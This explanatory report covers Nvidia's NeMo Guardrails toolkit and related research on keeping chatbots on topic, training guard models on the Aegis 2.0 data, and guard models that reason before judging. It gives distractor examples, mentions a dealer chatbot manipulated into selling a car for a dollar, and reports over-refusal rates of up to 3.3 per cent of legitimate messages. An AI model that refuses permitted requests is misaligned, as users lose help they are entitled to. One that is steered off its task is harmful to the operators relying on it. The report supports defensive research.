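Recent development has focused on checking inputs and outputs rather than scripting conversations. In an earlier set of *Release Notes*, Nvidia ruled out using dialog rails with advanced reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Version 0.22.0 added support for these models to IORails, a separate engine for input and output rails, according to its *Release Notes*. IORails can run any built-in check that doesn't need information from Colang, so developers can now use much of the toolkit without the language Rebedea worked on at RoboSelf.

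Since version 0.24.0, the toolkit reports an error when it can't read a safety model's verdict, according to Nvidia's *Release Notes*. Previously, it could count the check as passed. If an output check breaks down while the bot is sending its response piece by piece, IORails blocks the response. The same release lets a developer run the input and output checks on existing messages without generating a reply, which makes the testing called for in the 2023 paper easier.

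The latest version, 0.25.0, came out on 19 November 2026. By early December, the toolkit had about 5.3 million downloads, including 479,000 in the previous 30 days, according to pepy.tech's *nemoguardrails* page. It must have far fewer users, because many software projects download their components again each time they run a test.

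## What has Rebedea worked on with Parisien, Sreedhar and Ghosh, and what is their role now?

Christopher Parisien and Makesh Narsimhan Sreedhar were among Rebedea's co-authors on the NeMo Guardrails paper, and both kept working with Rebedea at Nvidia. Shaona Ghosh became a co-author in 2024. NeMo Guardrails puts rules around an already trained model, but in most of the later papers the group trained models instead, some to stay on topic and others to judge whether a conversation is safe.

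### The three colleagues

Parisien, a senior manager, leads Nvidia's research on safety, security and dialogue in LLMs, according to the biographies in *Guardrails and Security for LLMs* (Rebedea, Derczynski and colleagues, 2025). Parisien has a doctorate in computational linguistics from Toronto and was chief technology officer of NexJ Health, a health platform. Nvidia's undated profile, *Christopher Parisien*, describes work on conversational AI for healthcare and probably predates the current job.

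Sreedhar is a research scientist with a master's degree from the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Nvidia's *Makesh Sreedhar* lists Sreedhar in the company's Dialog Research group, working on model alignment and guardrails. Ghosh is a senior research scientist who leads work on content moderation and previously worked at Apple for six years. Ghosh also chairs the AI risk and reliability group at MLCommons, which produces an AI safety benchmark.

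Parisien, Sreedhar and Ghosh all worked with Rebedea on the Aegis 2.0 safety dataset, a conference tutorial and a paper about keeping models on topic, according to the publication list *Traian Rebedea*. Parisien and Sreedhar also co-wrote the papers on dialogue policies and on guard models that reason.

### Training a chatbot to stay on topic

Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024), in *CantTalkAboutThis*, wanted developers to be able to write topical rules in ordinary language instead of Colang, as instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. Chatbots already accept instructions of this kind but often fail to keep to them. The paper mentions a car dealer's bot that agreed to sell a Chevrolet for a dollar. (The preprint lists Sreedhar first and the published version Rebedea.)

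The researchers used LLMs to produce the training data:

1. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 60 scenarios in each of nine domains, including health, banking and travel.
2. For each scenario, it wrote detailed instructions on what the bot should discuss, in what order and tone, and what it should avoid.
3. An LLM wrote two conversations per scenario in which the bot follows the instructions, 1,080 in all.
4. An LLM wrote five distractors for each conversation and chose where to insert them. A distractor is a user message that draws the bot away from its task.

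Suppose the bot's task is to book flights, and it has just confirmed one to Miami. In one distractor, the user asks for a good book to read. In another, the user asks for the best beaches near Miami. In the training data, the correct response to both is a standard apology saying that the bot can only answer questions related to the scenario. The model also trains on ordinary messages that it should answer, so it can't just learn to refuse every message. The beach question is harder to recognise as off topic than the book question, because a traveller might well ask it and only the bot's instructions make it off topic.

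The team made one version of the conversations and distractors with GPT-4 Turbo. They made another with Mixtral, an open model, because OpenAI's terms rule out commercial use of models trained on GPT-4 Turbo's output. They then trained an in-house Nvidia model with 43 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and kept the banking conversations for testing.

Most of the machine-written distractors were easy, so two experts in dialogue systems wrote harder ones for 20 of the banking conversations. The table gives the percentage of distractors each model deflected.

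| Model | Distractors by GPT-4 Turbo | Distractors by people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74.0 | 52.5 |
| Mixtral | 47.3 | 5.0 |
| Nvidia 43B, before topic training | 22.9 | 10.1 |
| Nvidia 43B, trained on GPT-4 Turbo data | 99.2 | 74.7 |
| Nvidia 43B, trained on Mixtral data | 99.8 | 94.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, before topic training | not reported | 16.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on Mixtral data | not reported | 81.0 |

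The scoring favoured the trained models somewhat, because it counted a reply as a refusal if it contained phrases such as "I am sorry", and these models had learned a standard refusal word for word. But this can't explain much of the gap, because GPT-4 Turbo caught only 58 per cent of the human-written distractors even when the researchers asked it directly whether the latest message respected the scenario and let it reason step by step.

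The large model trained on Mixtral data caught the most distractors, but it also refused 3.3 per cent of the messages it should have answered. Conversations in the dataset average about ten user messages, so if the errors are independent, more than a quarter of conversations that long would contain at least one wrong refusal. The small Llama model wrongly refused only 0.5 per cent of messages, which would affect about one such conversation in twenty. A bank would probably prefer the small model, even though it misses more distractors.

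Some of the labels are debatable too. In one test scenario a customer is closing an account, and the human-written distractor is a question about how many transactions are pending. Many bank clerks would treat that as part of closing the account. Sreedhar and colleagues acknowledge that subtle changes of topic are highly subjective, and that their human-written test is small and covers only banking.

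Models without topic training also became easier to distract as a conversation went on. Nvidia's 43B model engaged with 22 per cent of distractors at the first turn and 86 per cent at the ninth. After topic training, it never engaged with more than 2 per cent.

The team also tested the topic-trained model on safety, although it had no specialised moderation training. It recognised 97 of the 100 dangerous prompts in SimpleSafetyTests, though it had already recognised 93 before the topic training. On ToxicChat, a larger set of user messages, its F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.54, almost level with Meta's Llama Guard at 0.55. The F1 score falls when a model misses harmful messages or raises false alarms, and a model that does neither scores 1.

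Developers who prefer explicit conversation flows still have to write them. In *Unsupervised Extraction of Dialogue Policies from Conversations*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2024) described a tool to help conversation designers do this. It uses LLMs to convert recorded conversations into canonical forms, combines these into a network and extracts dialogue flows from it with graph algorithms.

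### Aegis 2.0: data for guard models

A guard model judges whether a prompt or response breaks a safety policy. Training one takes many labelled examples, and companies could not freely use most of the existing ones. Meta had not released the data behind Llama Guard. GPT-4, whose terms restrict commercial use, wrote most of WildGuardMix, a public collection of 92,000 examples. In *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) set out to build a dataset without these restrictions.

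It contains 34,248 samples, of which 16,880 are prompts alone and 17,368 are prompts with responses. The prompts come from existing collections, including known jailbreaks. An early Mistral model wrote most of the responses and complied with many harmful requests, so the team had Google's Gemma 2 write another 5,200 responses that refuse or redirect.

Twelve annotators labelled the conversations, with at least three labels for each. They chose from 12 main hazard categories, such as violence, self-harm and privacy. If none fitted, they could describe the hazard in their own words, and the researchers later sorted these descriptions into nine finer categories, including malware, fraud and unauthorised advice. Annotators could also mark unclear cases "Needs Caution". They agreed with one another about 74 per cent of the time, so a guard model can't be expected to match every label.

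The annotators judged whole conversations. If a user asked how to steal a car and the bot refused, the conversation counted as unsafe because of the request, even though the refusal is what a developer wants. Giving the response the same label would teach a guard model to block refusals, so the team had three LLMs vote separately on the responses in conversations marked unsafe.

This mattered more than any other choice they tested. In a version of the guard model without the finer categories or the extra refusals, the LLMs' votes raised F1 from 0.511 to 0.753 on one test of responses and from 0.521 to 0.789 on another. The team chose the three LLMs partly by how well their labels matched those of WildGuard, a guard model trained on WildGuardMix, and this may have helped the team's model on WildGuard's own test.

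The finished guard model is a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The table compares its F1 scores with those of two competing models. The first two columns show scores for prompts and the next two show scores for responses.

| Guard model | OpenAI Moderation | WildGuardTest | WildGuardTest | XSTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.788 | 0.768 | 0.700 | 0.904 | 0.790 |
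| WildGuard | 0.721 | 0.889 | 0.754 | 0.947 | 0.828 |
| Aegis 2.0 model | 0.770 | 0.821 | 0.757 | 0.883 | 0.808 |
| Aegis 2.0 model with topic data | 0.810 | 0.816 | 0.775 | 0.862 | 0.816 |

Ghosh and colleagues report that their model beats Llama Guard 3. They give Llama Guard 3 an average of 0.764, but its four scores average 0.790 when calculated as for the Aegis models. The lead is small, and without the topic data each model wins two of the four comparisons. The result against WildGuard is more impressive, because WildGuard had an advantage on three of the four scores. According to the paper, WildGuardTest and XSTest are close to WildGuard's training data. The Aegis model scored higher on the OpenAI test.

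The last row shows the effect of adding the CantTalkAboutThis conversations to the training data. The average improved only slightly, but the researchers mainly wanted to know whether the data would help the model apply rules it hadn't been trained on. After training, they added four new categories to its policy and tested it on synthetic prompts. F1 rose from 0.895 to 0.941 for medical advice, 0.875 to 0.890 for legal advice, 0.722 to 0.748 for financial advice and 0.699 to 0.772 for requests to generate explicit images. This makes sense, because every conversation in the topic data comes with its own rules, so a model can't do well by memorising one fixed list.

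The dataset is mainly in English, all twelve annotators lived in the United States, and the team was still collecting examples of threats and of sexual content involving minors. Nvidia trained a content-safety service for NeMo Guardrails on an Aegis dataset of more than 35,000 samples. This may have been a different version, since the paper gives a slightly different figure.

### Guard models that reason first

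Most guard models give a verdict straight away. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) tested models that write out their reasoning first. Other researchers had already built such models. This team wanted to know how much training data the models need, how long the reasoning should be and how well the models handle a developer's own policy.

They gave the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 a safety policy, a conversation and the correct label, and asked it to explain the label. They removed explanations that repeated themselves, rambled or mentioned having been given the answer, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the rest. The smaller model therefore learned from explanations written to justify a known label. The team did not thoroughly check whether these explanations were correct, so developers should be cautious about treating the model's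 explanation as the real reason for its decision.

The table gives average F1 scores. All the models in it trained on WildGuardMix or part of it.

| Version of the guard model | Standard safety tests | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Full reasoning, all examples | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| Full reasoning, 5,000 examples | 0.842 | 0.871 |
| Full reasoning, 500 examples | 0.828 | 0.864 |
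| One sentence of reasoning | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| Dual mode, reasoning off | 0.847 | 0.855 |
| Dual mode, reasoning on | 0.846 | 0.868 |

On the standard tests, training on 5,000 examples worked as well as training on the whole set. The result for 500 examples is harder to interpret because that model went through them 50 times. With the same number of passes as the larger sets, a model trained on 500 examples averaged only 0.746, below the 0.774 that Llama 3.1 scored with no guard training. The team concludes that reasoning models need much less data than others. But in this experiment they trained only reasoning models on the smaller sets, so a model without reasoning might also have done well with 5,000 examples.

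On the standard tests, reasoning added only 0.009, a small gain given that models trained on different random sets of 5,000 examples varied by about 0.005. It helped more with custom policies, especially those that contradict the training policy. For example, a film studio might allow graphic descriptions of violence in scripts. A guard model that has learned to treat such descriptions as unsafe would block them unless it considered the studio's policy. On CoSApien, which tests policies of this kind, reasoning raised F1 from 0.818 to 0.882. On DynaGuardrail, whose rules overlap more with the training policy, F1 rose only from 0.871 to 0.876.

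Topic data helped here too. When the team added the CantTalkAboutThis conversations, with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, the average on custom policies rose from 0.871 to 0.893, the paper's best result on these tests.

The model took 0.019 seconds per message on average without reasoning. Full reasoning, at about 300 tokens (words or parts of words), took 171 per cent longer, or about 0.051 seconds. A single sentence of reasoning, at about 15 tokens, took 35 per cent longer than no reasoning, or about 0.026 seconds. The team measured this on eight graphics processors that handled many messages at once, so a user waiting for one verdict would wait longer than these averages. One sentence of reasoning was enough for the standard tests, but it lost most of the benefit on custom policies.

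The dual-mode model avoids some of this trade-off. Half of its training examples included reasoning, and a marker showed which ones did, so a developer can switch reasoning on or off. With reasoning off, the model was as fast as the ordinary guard model and scored higher on both kinds of test. Developers could leave reasoning off for a fixed policy and turn it on for a new one.

The team looked for examples that a trained model judged correctly in only two or three of four attempts, and trained on these again. That improved the score by about 0.5 per cent, but reinforcement learning on the same difficult examples made the overall score worse. All the data was in English.

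### A released model, a tutorial and newer papers

Nvidia has since released a smaller guard model with the same switch, Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B. Rebedea, Prayaga and co-authors including Sreedhar and Parisien presented it in *Custom Policy Enforcement with Reasoning*, an article on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The article is about companies whose rules don't fit a standard safety policy, for example in online shopping, telecommunications and healthcare. Nvidia recommends turning reasoning on for complex or new policies and off for standard ones, much as the 2025 paper did. The licence in Nvidia's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* includes the terms for Google's Gemma models, so the model is presumably based on Gemma. The team had repeated its main experiments on a Gemma model of the same size.

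On 27 July 2025, Rebedea, Parisien, Sreedhar and Ghosh were among the ten presenters of a tutorial at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in Vienna. Another presenter was Leon Derczynski, who heads work on garak, a program that scans LLMs for vulnerabilities, according to Nvidia's *Leon Derczynski*. The outline in ACL's *Guardrails and Security for LLMs* (2025) gives half an hour each to content moderation, LLM security and dialogue rails, with shorter parts on subjects such as multilingual safety. The presenters wanted to cover whole conversations as well as single-prompt attacks, including ways to get around topical rails.

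In 2026 Rebedea co-wrote papers with Parisien on automated testing of models and with Sreedhar on protecting AI agents from attack, according to the paper listing *Traian Rebedea*.

### Rebedea's present role at Nvidia

Sources give two titles for Rebedea's job at Nvidia. RoNLP lists Rebedea as a Principal Applied Data Scientist working in dialogue research. The page is undated, and although other entries mention degrees awarded in 2026, Rebedea's may be much older. The July 2025 abstract of the ACL tutorial gives the title as Principal Research Scientist and lists Rebedea's main subjects as dialogue and safety, including the safety and security of LLMs in multi-turn conversations.

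Principal Research Scientist is the better answer, because it appears in a dated publication that Rebedea co-wrote. Rebedea almost certainly held that title in mid-2025. They probably still work at Nvidia, because they published with Nvidia colleagues in April and June 2026, but those papers could report earlier work, and their title may have changed since mid-2025.
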